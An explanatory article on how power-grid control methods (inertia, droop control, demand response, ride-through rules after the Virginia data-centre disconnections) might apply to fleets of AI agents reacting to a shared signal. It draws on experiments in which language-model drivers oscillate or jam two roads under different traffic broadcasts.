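# Can power-grid stability methods keep many AI agents from oscillating?

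## How a grid stays in balance and how a feedback loop comes to oscillate

An electricity grid connects power stations to customers, and generation has to match consumption at every moment. Automatic controllers do most of the matching. Each one measures a signal, such as the frequency of the current or a price, and changes how much power a machine produces or uses. Because many controllers read the same signal, they can react together, and if their combined reaction is too strong or too late, it causes the swings they are meant to correct. Power engineers have developed methods for keeping these swings small.

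AI agents can end up in a similar position. An AI agent here means an AI system, usually a language model, that reads information and chooses actions without a person approving each one. A fleet is a large number of agents or devices that draw on one limited resource, even if they have different owners. If every agent in a fleet reads the same congestion report, they may all leave a busy server in the same minute and crowd the next one.

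### Frequency and inertia

The wires of a grid store practically no energy, so any power that customers draw has to come from somewhere at that instant. When the power stations fall short, it comes out of the motion of their own machines. Conventional generators on one grid turn in lock step, and their speed sets the grid frequency, the rate at which the alternating current cycles: 50 times a second (50 hertz) in Europe and 60 in the United States. Excess demand slows the machines and the frequency falls. Excess supply speeds them up. One number therefore gives the state of the balance for the whole grid, and operators hold it within narrow limits. Britain's operator has to stay within 0.5 hertz of 50 and aims for 0.2, according to NESO's *What is frequency?*

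The energy stored in the spinning machines is the grid's inertia. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which thirty identical 1,000-megawatt generators supply a demand of 30,000 megawatts, and one fails. Customers still draw 30,000 megawatts, so each of the remaining 29 generators supplies an extra 34 megawatts from its rotational energy. Together they hold about 115 gigawatt-seconds of this energy (one gigawatt-second is a gigawatt sustained for one second), and the shortfall drains one gigawatt-second every second, a little under 1% of the total. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the generators slow by about half that percentage, and the frequency drops by 0.26 hertz in the first second. After about two seconds it reaches 59.5 hertz, at which circuit breakers in most of the United States begin to disconnect customers.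 A grid twice the size would take about twice as long to reach that frequency after losing the same generator.

Inertia gives a grid's controllers time to respond to an imbalance but doesn't correct the imbalance itself. The faster the controllers act, the less time they need. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect through power electronics and don't supply inertia by themselves, but they can respond many times faster than a steam valve. Denholm and colleagues point out that replacing conventional generators with them reduces both the inertia available and the inertia the grid needs.

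### Layers of control, from seconds to hours

The first correction comes from the generators. In older power stations, a pair of weights spun on the turbine shaft. When the shaft slowed, the weights sank inwards and moved a lever that let in more steam. Electronic sensors have mostly replaced the weights, but the valves still take time to move. Under a rule called droop control, each generator responds in proportion to the frequency deviation. The *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, gives 30 seconds as the usual time for this layer. Some services are much faster, including one NESO buys that responds within half a second.

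This first layer stops the fall but leaves the frequency somewhat below its target, and a second layer brings it back. A computer in the operator's control centre reads the remaining error every 4 to 10 seconds and sends instructions to power stations and other contracted providers. Under the rules in ENTSO-E's *European balancing platforms frequently asked questions*, providers must deliver the full amount of this automatic reserve within 5 minutes. Staff can also call on a further reserve by hand, due within 12.5 minutes. Tchawou Tchuisseu, Gomila and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of dynamic-demand-control appliances on the power grid frequency*, simulated the sequence for a grid the size of Britain's. When a load of 1,320 megawatts was suddenly added to an existing 36,000, the frequency fell to 49.93 hertz. The first layer stopped the fall within tens of seconds, and the second took about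 12 minutes to return the frequency to 50 hertz.

Markets are the slowest layer. Companies trade power ahead of time, and each is financially responsible for sticking to its plan. The Dutch operator TenneT settles deviations from these plans for each quarter-hour at an imbalance price. A company pays that price if its deviation made the national imbalance worse and receives it if its deviation helped.

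Each layer acts more slowly than the one before, so it responds to a frequency that the faster layer has already steadied. This mostly works. In 2025 the grid frequency in continental Europe was more than 0.05 hertz off target for 13,922 minutes, about 2.6% of the year, against a permitted 15,000 minutes; in 2023 the total exceeded that limit. Some deviations come from breakdowns, but ENTSO-E also lists power stations starting and stopping at the change of the hour, which many owners do at the same time as part of ordinary market behaviour.

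### Customers as controllers

For most of the grid's history, only the supply side adjusted to keep it in balance. In demand response, electricity users change their consumption in response to a price, a frequency reading or an instruction. The form based on frequency readings goes back to Fred Schweppe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His patent application, *Frequency adaptive, power-energy re-scheduler* (Schweppe, 1979), proposed that supply and demand should respond to each other instead of supply always following demand. The idea relies on uses whose timing is flexible. A water heater or a refrigerator needs a certain amount of energy over some hours, but the exact minutes don't matter as they do for a lamp. Schweppe's demonstration device ran a pump that filled a storage tank. It measured the frequency every 32 cycles, about twice a second, and used the frequency and the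 water level to decide whether to run the pump, so that the tank stayed between its limits and the pump ran less when the grid was short of power.

Schweppe expected that many such devices, each controlling a small part of the load, would make the grid more stable and blackouts less likely. That is probably right if the devices act at different moments. If they all have the same frequency threshold, they switch off together and later switch back on together. Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues cite earlier work in which this synchronized switching made the grid's frequency oscillate.

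Smart appliances took a long time to get from the patent to trials. A project at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) worked on using demand as a frequency-controlled reserve from 2008 to 2012. Texas now lets fast-responding, non-critical loads provide part of the stability that inertia used to provide. TenneT accepts pools of small assets as providers, so batteries and car chargers too small to qualify alone can take part.

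Data centres may be the next to help balance the grid. *GridPilot* (Constantinescu and Atienza, 2026) measured how long a computer with three graphics processors, of the kind that runs AI, took to cut its power after a grid trigger. The median was 97 milliseconds and the slowest of 90 trials took 101, well within the 700 that the strictest Nordic reserve allows. The test does not show how the thousands of processors in a data centre would behave together. A fixed program of fewer than 400 lines, rather than an AI agent, controlled the fast response by looking up the new power limit in a table.

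### Gain and delay in a shower

A governor, Schweppe's pump and a bather at a shower tap all use negative feedback, which means that each measures an error and acts to reduce it. The bather, for example, turns the heat up when the water is too cold and down when it is too hot. How well this works depends on gain and delay. Gain is how strongly the controller reacts to a given error. Delay is the time between a change in the system and the moment the response takes effect.

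In a shower with a long pipe between the tap and the head, a bather who finds the water cold turns up the hot tap. Nothing changes at first because the hot water is still on its way, so the bather turns the tap further. By the time the water at the head reaches the right temperature, the pipe already holds several seconds' worth of hotter water. When that water scalds the bather, he turns the tap down hard, and the pipe fills with cold water. The overshoot requires both a strong correction and a delay. Gentle turns would have left little excess heat in the pipe, and a very short pipe would have had no room for it.

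Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, puts the whole situation in one line:

$$\frac{dT(t)}{dt} = -k\,T(t-d)$$

Here $T$ is how far the water is from the ideal temperature, $d$ is the delay and $k$ is the gain. The left side is the rate at which the temperature is changing now, and the right side is a correction based on what the bather felt $d$ seconds ago. The outcome depends on the product $kd$. Below about 0.37, the temperature settles without swinging. Between 0.37 and about 1.57, it overshoots, but each swing is smaller than the last. Above 1.57, the swings grow. Suppose the delay is five seconds. If the bather changes the temperature by 0.05 degrees per second for every degree of error, the product is 0.25 and the temperature settles without swinging. At 0.2 degrees per second, the product is 1 and the swings fade. At 0.4, the product is 2 and the swings grow until the tap reaches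 its stop.

The University of Cambridge's *Process Control* describes a teaching experiment that shows the same behaviour. Students regulate an electric shower heater using a temperature sensor 2.5 metres downstream. Raising the gain brings the water to its target faster and leaves a smaller final error, until at some setting the temperature starts to oscillate widely. Lowering the gain stops the oscillation but makes the control slower and less accurate.

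The handout also explains that a purely proportional correction never reaches the target because the heater has to stay on, and it stays on only while some error remains. A second term that adds up past errors removes the remaining error. The grid splits the same two jobs between its layers, so the first layer leaves the frequency slightly off and the second restores it.

A designer who knows the delay in advance can compensate for it, according to *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025). The paper also gives an example where the lag of the controller's own machinery matters too, and the controller amplifies what it should regulate.

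Several bathers can cause this together even if none of them would alone. Suppose seven people in a changing room share one water temperature that each can adjust, and each has a product of 0.25. Their corrections add up, so the combined product is 7 times 0.25, or 1.75, which is past the limit.

Separate taps don't necessarily help. *Taking a shower in Youth Hostels* (2008) models bathers who each have their own tap but share a limited supply of hot water. Once their combined requests exceed the supply, everyone's share shrinks in proportion, so one bather's adjustment changes the temperature for the others, who then adjust their own taps. The textbook *Strategic Modelling and Business Dynamics* simulates two showers linked in this way and finds that the bathers do no better however long they keep adjusting. Each uses a strategy suited to a single shower and can't tell from inside the cubicle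 that there is a second one.

### A signal from physics and a signal from an institution

Grid controllers read two quite different kinds of shared signal. Frequency comes with the electricity. Lu and Ross (2025), in *An Analogy of Frequency Droop Control for Grid-forming Sources*, compare the machines on a grid to water vessels joined by pipes: pour water into one and the level soon settles at the same new height in all of them. Anyone with a wall socket can read it. Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues did so with a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and could detect changes smaller than a thousandth of a hertz. (The level is not perfectly common at every instant. Iberia and eastern Europe swung against each other for about three minutes shortly before the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, as Bialek, in *Iberian blackout*, describes.)

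A price exists only because somebody calculates it. TenneT ranks the offers of reserve power by cost, derives the imbalance price from the highest one it has had to use, and publishes live updates. Companies can then deliberately depart from their own plans and earn money if this helps the national balance. An institution has chosen the formula, the interval between updates and who gets to see them, and each of these choices can add delay or prompt more companies to move at once. However, an institution can revise a badly designed price, which it could not do with frequency.

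Berger and Schweppe (1989), in *Real Time Pricing to Assist in Load Frequency Control*, asked how fast a price could usefully change. A utility could hardly compute and send a price within seconds, so they proposed fixing a formula beforehand and letting each plant calculate the price from the frequency it measured. In their small model, this removed the overshoot in the utility's own plant and reduced the frequency deviation, an improvement they called "not remarkable". They had already set the utility's controls tight, and tightening them further made the response oscillate more.

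### From the grid to a fleet of AI agents

The comparison between grids and AI agents has four parts: the signal, the resource, the controllers, and the operator responsible for the whole.

| | Power grid | Shared servers | Roads | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared signal | Frequency or imbalance price | Reported load or waiting time | Reported travel times | Market price |
| Limited resource | Power available at that moment | Computing capacity | Road space | Offers to buy and sell |
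| Controllers | Governors, batteries, chargers | AI agents placing jobs | AI agents choosing routes | AI agents placing orders |
| Operator | Transmission system operator | Cloud provider | Road authority or navigation service | Exchange |

In each column, the controllers' combined actions change the signal they read next, and the change takes time to show up. That is enough to make a system a feedback loop, but a system needs more than that to be a grid.

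Most of the signals in the last three columns are published, so they arrive with whatever delay the publisher adds. The closest equivalent to grid frequency is probably the waiting time an agent experiences directly, but that differs from server to server. Inertia has no obvious counterpart either, although a queue of unfinished jobs may absorb a sudden change for a while. An engineer sets a governor's gain and can look it up, but nobody sets a gain for a language model deciding whether to move a job. The model may also react differently to the same reading on another day or after an update. A grid operator can refuse to connect equipment that breaks the technical rules, whereas the agents on a road or in a market may belong to thousands of owners who have agreed to no common rules.

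Grid engineers know roughly how strongly and how late each controller responds, so they can calculate how strongly a feedback loop can react before it becomes unstable. Whether their methods would also keep oscillations bounded when the controllers are AI agents is an open question. Someone would first have to measure how the agents respond, and those responses may later change.

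## Telling apart the ways many controllers fail together

It is worth checking whether a feedback loop is causing a fleet's swings before calculating how strongly the fleet may react. Controllers can also move together because they follow the same clock, because demand they postponed returns all at once, or because protective equipment disconnects them from the grid. Weakening their response to the signal calms a feedback loop, but it doesn't help when, for example, a thousand timers all start at midnight.

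| Failure | Cause | What the record shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronised step | A common clock time or threshold | One abrupt change, at the same times each day or at the same value of the signal | Different times or thresholds |
| Oscillation | Controllers chase a signal that they themselves move | Repeated swings in both load and signal, which persist or grow | A weaker or faster response |
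| Rebound | Postponed demand returns | A dip in load, then a peak above the usual level, then fading swings | A gradual return |
| Mass disconnection | Protective equipment with similar settings | A sudden loss of load just after a fault, sometimes lasting hours | Settings that tolerate brief faults |

One failure can set off another, so a single record may contain several of them.

### Steps at a clock time or a threshold

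Demand for electricity changes smoothly through the morning, but companies trade power in blocks of constant output. Suppose demand rises by 6,000 megawatts an hour, and the companies sell hourly blocks that match the average demand in each hour. Just before the hour, the power stations produce 3,000 megawatts too little. Then the next block begins, and they produce 3,000 too much. The frequency falls towards the end of each hour and jumps at the start of the next. In the evening, when demand is falling, the pattern reverses. Quarter-hour blocks would cut the mismatch to 750 megawatts, though it would occur four times as often. Real power stations take minutes to change their output, which softens the jump.

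ENTSO-E's total for 2025, 2.6% of the year, also includes deviations after breakdowns, so such steps account for at most that much time in continental Europe. For the same reason, nobody can tell from the total whether shorter trading blocks brought the improvement since 2023.

Electricity tariffs can also produce steps, because appliances across a country may switch on together if a cheap rate starts at a fixed time. In *Impact of Large Scale Demand Side Response on System Frequency*, Qazi, Rather and Flynn simulated this on a projected 2020 grid for the island of Ireland, with a peak demand of 6,900 megawatts. They raised demand suddenly by 5, 10, 15 or 20% in each hour of four representative days. The frequency stayed above the limit of 49.2 hertz for rises of up to 10%, but fell below it for most of the 15% rises. They thought a sudden change of 20% unlikely in practice and included it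 as a worst case.

They then added the same amounts gradually, at 20 or 50 megawatts a minute. At the faster rate, a rise of 500 megawatts takes ten minutes. The frequency fell less, and it never changed faster than the permitted half a hertz per second. Some of the larger increases still took it below 49.2 hertz, for instance during the morning rise, when the power stations were already increasing their output and could add little more. Gradual increases therefore limit how fast the frequency changes more reliably than how far it falls.

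If enough controllers share a threshold, they all act at once, as they would with a shared clock, but they do so when the signal reaches that value and not at a set time of day. For example, German rules had solar installations switch off together when the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz.

### Oscillation, and refrigerators that fall into step

Controllers can oscillate together without following a clock. They push the signal past its target, react to the overshoot and push it back, so load and signal swing at the same pace. That pace depends mostly on the delay. In the shower equation, when the swings neither fade nor grow, one full swing takes four times the delay, or 20 seconds for a five-second delay. Companies in Belgium have caused swings by reacting to the same imbalance price, and simulated refrigerators have done so by reacting to grid frequency.

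A refrigerator's thermostat runs the compressor until the temperature reaches a lower limit, then leaves it off until the temperature reaches an upper one. In an undisturbed population, fridges are at different points in this cycle, so their total consumption is nearly constant. Kremers, González de Durana and Barambones (2013), in *Emergent synchronisation properties of a refrigerator demand side management system*, simulated such a population on an island grid, modelling each fridge individually and connecting them all to a model of the grid's frequency. The fridges supported the grid's fastest reserve by switching off when the frequency was low, a simple form of load shedding. The fridges synchronised, and both their consumption and the frequency began to oscillate.

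This kind of load shedding doesn't depend on where each fridge is in its cycle, so all the running fridges switch off together and later restart at nearly the same time. The added load may then pull the frequency down far enough to switch them off again.

Webborn and MacKay studied a gentler rule and came to a more hopeful result. In their model, both temperature limits move with the frequency:

$$T_\pm(f) = T_\pm^0 - \beta f$$

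Here $f$ is the deviation from 50 hertz, $T_+^0$ and $T_-^0$ are the usual upper and lower limits, and $\beta$ is the fridge's sensitivity in degrees per hertz. Webborn (2018), in *The dynamics of thermostatically controlled loads for power system frequency control*, tried sensitivities from 1.2 to 6. At 1.2, a fall of 0.1 hertz raises both limits by 0.12 degrees. Only the running fridges within 0.12 degrees of their lower limit switch off at once, and the rest keep running for a while.

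Webborn and MacKay (2017), in *A Stability Analysis of Thermostatically Controlled Loads for Power System Frequency Control*, assumed that all fridges were identical, which they took to be the worst case. They found that an evenly spread population is stable, so it returns to an even spread after a small disturbance. A fully synchronised population is unstable, so a small difference between fridges grows and they fall out of step. They therefore suggested that synchronisation might be less of a danger than engineers had feared.

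However, in their own simulations using historical data from the British grid, identical fridges synchronised significantly. Very slight differences between the fridges removed the effect.

The mathematics and the simulations are compatible, because the stability results concern small departures from two extreme states, an even spread and complete synchrony. A real grid disturbs its fridges constantly, and sometimes strongly. There are also many states between the two extremes, such as a few large groups that each switch together. Webborn simulated two such groups, which merged in some cases and stayed apart in others.

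These results and the island simulation rest on different assumptions. Kremers and colleagues used a load-shedding rule, whereas Webborn and MacKay let the limits slide, so that the coldest fridges respond first. The island was probably also easier to disturb, because a small grid has less inertia. The sliding rule cannot fully explain the different results, though, because identical fridges synchronised under it too. Webborn concludes that engineers should always expect synchronisation in an identical population, and that the natural variety of household appliances is enough to prevent it. AI agents that run the same model with the same instructions may be more like the identical fridges than the varied ones.

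### Rebound after an interruption

A fridge that has been off for ten minutes has to remove the heat that leaked in. In *Analysing the Impact of Large-scale Decentralised Demand Side Response on Frequency Stability*, Qazi and Flynn examined what happens when a whole country's fridges do this at once. They modelled the 1.65 million households of the Republic of Ireland, with ten basic types of appliance and people who open the doors more often during the day than at night. In the model, they kept the fridges off for 5 to 25 minutes, then let them return to normal.

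Consumption peaked above its earlier level and then fell into a trough. Longer interruptions gave higher peaks and deeper troughs. A simplified example shows why. Suppose each fridge runs for 20 minutes in every hour, so a third are running at any moment. During a 5-minute interruption, another twelfth become due to start. When the power returns, five-twelfths run at once, which is 1.25 times the usual consumption. After a 25-minute interruption, three-quarters run at once, or 2.25 times the usual. These fridges then reach their lower temperature limits at around the same time and switch off, which produces the trough.

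A rebound can look like an oscillation on a load chart, and the pace of the swings may not distinguish the two, because both roughly follow the fridges' cooling cycle. The swings after a rebound would occur even if the grid frequency stayed constant, and they fade as the fridges fall out of step again. An oscillation lasts because the fridges keep changing the frequency and reacting to it. A large rebound could start an oscillation since, as Qazi and Flynn point out, the returning load can cause a second dip in frequency after the grid has recovered from the first.

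The same could happen on shared servers. If AI agents hold back their jobs during congestion and all resume when it clears, the delayed jobs arrive at once, and the longer the agents wait, the more jobs build up.

### The disconnection of July 2024

The clearest example of a mass disconnection comes from Northern Virginia, which has a high concentration of data centres. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's large grids, reconstructed the event in its *Incident Review*. At about seven in the evening on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor, a device that protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. Equipment at each end of the line cut the power and then tried three times to restore it, in case the fault had cleared. The fault had not cleared, and the two ends mostly tried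 at different moments, so the grid had six short faults in 82 seconds.

Each fault cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds. The grid's protection cleared every fault correctly and disconnected no customers, but the data centres disconnected themselves and moved about 1,500 megawatts of load to backup power. The grid operators had not expected this.

Backup systems differ in how they return load to the grid. In many data centres, batteries take over during a voltage dip and hand the load back once the voltage recovers, so the grid loses it only briefly. Others use a flywheel that keeps the supply going until a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch these back by hand. Most of the disruption came from another rule, under which some data centres move to backup power after too many voltage dips, typically three within a minute, and stay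 on it until someone reconnects them. NERC (2025) has called this the "3 strikes you're out" philosophy.

At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. This raised the frequency to 60.047 hertz, and it took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators switched off equipment that supports it, but the grid was never in serious danger.

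Each setting was reasonable on its own, since a data centre loses little by moving to its batteries and may lose a great deal by staying on a failing supply. The trouble came from many sites making the same choice. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the industry copied its reference designs from one campus to the next, and with them the same reactions to faults. Nobody had coordinated the counting rule with the way transmission lines restore themselves. An AI agent that abandons a service after three failed requests follows much the same rule, and if thousands of agents share it, a few short interruptions could make them all abandon the service.

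A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reports that data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected after a fault on another 230-kilovolt line. This raised the voltage, which caused a second wave of 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 megawatts. The first wave triggered the second, as in a feedback loop, but the cascade ran in only one direction because the disconnected sites did not quickly reconnect and lower the voltage again.

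### What regulators have required since

In a January 2025 review, NERC asked grid companies to study how much load a fault could disconnect, to account for this when they set their lines to restore themselves, and to agree with large customers on how quickly those customers may reconnect. NERC could require little of the data centres themselves because its binding standards did not cover them.

In May 2026, NERC issued an alert listing essential actions, with replies due by 3 August. It intended the alert as a stopgap while it wrote standards (NERC, 2026). According to Savalia, NERC asked planners to collect the settings of data centres' backup systems and protective devices, the voltage at which the sites reconnect, and how fast their load returns.

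The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC in the United States, then set deadlines. Its order of 16 July, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), requires NERC to file its first standards by 31 December 2026, write rules for registering the companies concerned, and submit a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. The large disconnection in Virginia came six days after the order.

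NERC (2026) released draft reliability standards for comment in August. They cover connection studies and modelling data, the exchange of operating data, the coordination of protective equipment, and disturbance monitoring. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that they would apply to computing loads of at least 50 megawatts on lines of at least 100 kilovolts. The drafts passed a final industry ballot by mid-October. NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

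These first standards don't set a minimum depth and duration of voltage dip that a data centre must withstand without disconnecting, which is the requirement that would most directly prevent a repeat. PJM expects NERC to add this requirement, known as ride-through, in 2027. But on 16 November 2026, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve its own ride-through rules for computing loads of 50 megawatts or more, to take effect on 16 January 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would have at least a year. Texas has had ride-through rules since 1 August.

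PJM says that the electronics in solar and wind installations also used to disconnect during minor disturbances, and that it adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019. Savalia says mandatory standards eventually followed.

### Diagnosing from a record

A record can only show a failure that is slower than the interval between its measurements. The six voltage dips of July 2024 each lasted less than a tenth of a second, so a control-room computer that reads the grid every 4 to 10 seconds would probably have missed them all and shown only the loss of load. A swing that repeats every 20 seconds disappears from 15-minute averages. For a fleet of AI agents, the operator would need to know both when each agent read the signal and when it acted, because the gap between them is part of the delay.

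If the record is detailed enough, the quickest check is whether changes recur at the same minute on different days, which points to a schedule. The next is whether a fault or an interruption occurred shortly before the change. If the load disconnected within seconds of a fault and stayed off, protective equipment is the likely cause. If the load came back above its usual level, at least part of the swing is a rebound.

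If the record leaves the cause unclear, the operator can hold the signal constant for some of the controllers and watch whether they keep swinging. If they stop while the others continue, they were responding to the signal. Otherwise, they are following a schedule or working through a backlog. Nobody can hold a national grid's frequency constant for just a few thousand fridges without altering their sensors, but a cloud provider could quite easily send some of its AI agents an unchanging congestion report for a few minutes.

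## Testing whether AI agents on a shared signal oscillate

Sending some agents an unchanging report can diagnose a fleet that is already running. Before then, researchers can run a laboratory test in which they keep the resource the same, vary only what they tell the agents, and watch how the agents divide themselves up over many rounds.

When agents repeatedly choose between two identical options, such as two roads, three measurements describe the result. Imbalance is how far one road's share of the drivers is from one half, averaged over the rounds, and ranges from 0 to 0.5. The switching share is the fraction of drivers who change roads from one round to the next. The third measurement is the average travel time. Imbalance alone can't distinguish an oscillation from a permanent jam, because both overcrowd one road every round, but the switching share is high in an oscillation and low in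 a jam.

Two benchmarks are useful for judging a fleet. The best possible result comes from using both options equally. The result is slightly worse when each driver chooses independently by tossing a coin. Those drivers ignore the signal, so a fleet that does worse than they do would be better off ignoring it too.

### Fifty agents and two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, ran this test with 50 agents, all using OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini. Each simulated morning, every agent chose one of two identical roads. If $n$ of the $N$ drivers take a road, the trip on it lasts

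$$t = 20 + 80\,\frac{n}{N}$$

minutes. That is 60 minutes when the drivers split equally and close to 100 when nearly all of them take the same road. If $p$ is one road's share of the drivers, the average over everyone is

$$T = 60 + 160\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

Fifty coin tosses rarely come out at exactly 25 each, so random choice costs 60.8 minutes on average.

The prompt gave each agent the rules, the road it took and its travel time on each of the previous five days, and the day's traffic broadcast. It also asked the agent to consider how the other drivers might react. The broadcast had four versions. The first contained no report, and the second gave the previous day's travel times on both roads. The third was a tip naming the road with less traffic the day before. The fourth gave the same tip but warned that many drivers would probably see it and switch, so the named road might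 become congested. Each version had ten runs of 60 days.

| Daily broadcast | Imbalance | Switching share | Mean travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.48 | 0.99 | 96 |
| Yesterday's times | 0.23 | 0.66 | 71 |
| Tip | 0.13 | about 0.7 | 64 |
| Tip and warning | 0.47 | 0.07 | 95 |
| *Coin tosses* | 0.06 | 0.50 | 60.8 |
| *Equal use* | 0 | any | 60 |

Without a report, the agents oscillated in lockstep. In one run, they split 29 to 21 on the second day. All 29 on the slower road then switched, while 19 of the other 21 stayed, so the next split was 2 to 48. One road had been 4 cars above an even split, and a day later the other was 23 above, a gain of nearly six with a delay of one day. From then on, almost everyone changed roads every morning. These agents knew only their own travel times, so an operator can't prevent oscillation just by withholding the report.

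Yesterday's times produced swings that faded, and the tip alone kept the roads close to balance. The warning led about 96% of the agents to crowd onto one road and stay there. In a 47 to 3 split, a driver on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes and could cut this to 26.4 by switching if no one else switched. Few agents did, and the crowding persisted in all ten groups when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days.

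In explaining their choices, the agents mostly mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, although these explanations may not reflect how the model reached its choice. If each agent avoids the empty road because it expects the others to go there, the road stays empty and is named again in the next broadcast. This pattern is not an oscillation, and it does not resemble any of the grid failures described earlier. Unlike a governor, which corrects the error it measures, the agents responded to crowding with the wrong sign and preserved the crowding.

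An average of 96% of agents chose the previously emptier road when they had no report, compared with 4% when they had the warning. Both averages are 46 percentage points from an even split, which is why the two opposite behaviours produced almost equally bad results.

### Changing the message, the audience and the model

The current message mattered more than the agents' established habits. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with yesterday's times on day 31, at least 96% of the agents immediately chose the emptier road. This moved the jam to that road, but the swings then shrank, and travel times settled at 67 to 74 minutes. When they instead replaced the times with the warning, no agent took the road it named on the first day.

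Extra information could make the results worse. Adding the previous day's times to the tip raised the average from 64 to 80 minutes, and all five runs oscillated. But adding them to the warning lowered the average from 95 to 86 minutes.

The researchers also gave the warning to only some of the agents, while the rest received yesterday's times. In groups of 20, the average was 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned, 69 with ten, 80 with fifteen and 95 with all twenty. Warning a small minority helps because the two messages have opposite effects. About 70% of the agents who see the times choose the emptier road, compared with 4% of those who see the warning, so warning three in ten brings the overall share to roughly half. The actual groups were less balanced than this calculation predicts, probably because each group also reacts to the traffic that the other creates.

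Other models responded in the same direction but less strongly. The warning added about 3 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither met the researchers' full criteria for a jam that stays on one road. GPT-5.4 mini also avoided the lasting jam when it reasoned in text before answering, with averages of 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, jammed one road in all ten runs at its default reasoning setting, and the tip alone was enough to cause the jam. A newer model that reasons is not necessarily safer, so an operator would have to repeat the test after every change of model.

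Simulated learners are a poor substitute for the real agents. The researchers ran the same game with a standard mathematical model of drivers who favour whichever road has seemed faster. Publishing yesterday's times raised the simulated drivers' imbalance from 0.06 to 0.44 but halved the GPT agents' imbalance.

Language-model drivers can sometimes share two roads successfully. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) describes an earlier 20-day experiment in which the drivers settled into a split that made travel times equal on both roads. Ezaki and colleagues note that their prompt may encourage agents to second-guess one another, because it asks about other drivers' reactions in every condition.

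### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people to play in twelve groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter travel times. The half of the groups that saw yesterday's times averaged 62.0 minutes, and the half that saw the tip and warning averaged 61.8. Choosing by coin toss gives practically the same average, 62.0 minutes, in a group of this size. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 minutes with yesterday's times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning.

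Some people usually followed the broadcast, others usually avoided the road it favoured, and most kept to their habit throughout the session. These habits roughly cancelled out. When the tip came with the warning, 98 of the 100 agents followed it on fewer than a tenth of the days. The contrast resembles the one between varied and identical refrigerators, though the experiment doesn't prove that variety kept the human groups balanced.

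Another 240 people shared the roads with agents, and all of them received the warning. They knew that some players were AI but not how many. With 5 or 10 agents among the 20 drivers, the average stayed below 62 minutes because people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents, the five remaining people were too few to balance the roads. Even if all five take the road the agents leave empty, the 15 to 5 split averages 70 minutes, and these groups averaged 71. People in these groups averaged 44 minutes and agents averaged 80.

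Anyone who looks only at the total can therefore miss a fleet's poor behaviour when a few flexible participants compensate for it, much as reserves on a grid cover an imbalance until they run out. The comparison between group sizes is imperfect because the researchers first filled the groups that needed more people.

### When the resource has a hard limit

The roads could always carry everyone, if slowly, but many resources fail when too many users arrive at once. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. The agents used six small language models, so two of them had the same one. The models were released between 2019 and 2023 and had 124 to 410 million parameters (numbers adjusted during training).

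These agents didn't reason about the game. Each model read a list of how many agents had tried to use the resource in recent rounds and predicted the next number. A separate program turned the prediction into a probability $x$ that there would be room. The chance that the agent tried was then

$$q = d\,x + (1-d)(1-x)$$

where $d$ is the agent's disposition. An agent with $d=1$ tries when its model predicts room, and one with $d=0$ does the opposite.

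Johnson compared five kinds of population. The simplest tossed weighted coins, so that the average number of attempts to use the resource matched its capacity. The most sophisticated combined different models, adjusted their dispositions as they went, and formed groups of agents with similar dispositions. The coin tossers overloaded the resource least often when it could serve fewer than about half the agents, while the sophisticated populations almost never overloaded it when it could serve clearly more than half. The crossover stayed near one half in populations of 7, 11 and 15 agents.

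That number may be due more to the experiment's design than to AI. The dispositions started evenly spaced between 0 and 1, so their average was one half. If all the models make the same prediction, the average chance of trying is also one half, whatever the prediction is. On average, about 3.5 of the seven agents would try in each round, which is too many for a capacity of one but well under a capacity of six. The results fit this quite well. At a capacity of one, the most sophisticated population overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, and seven agents flipping fair coins would overload it in 94%. The dispositions drifted during the runs, so this can't be the full explanation.

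The comparison also favours the simplest population, which contains no language model, because its coins are weighted by the capacity, a figure the other agents never see. Johnson argues that small models are realistic for devices that must run without an internet connection, but the result provides little evidence about current commercial agents, which can read instructions and reason about one another.

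Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested larger models and told them the capacity. With four agents and room for two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%. Agents choosing by coin toss would overload it in 31.25%. The agents' assigned personalities also had a large effect. In groups of three with room for one, overload rates ranged from 25% for cautious agents to 89% for optimistic ones. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that such differences between runs may explain part of the gap between large and small models.

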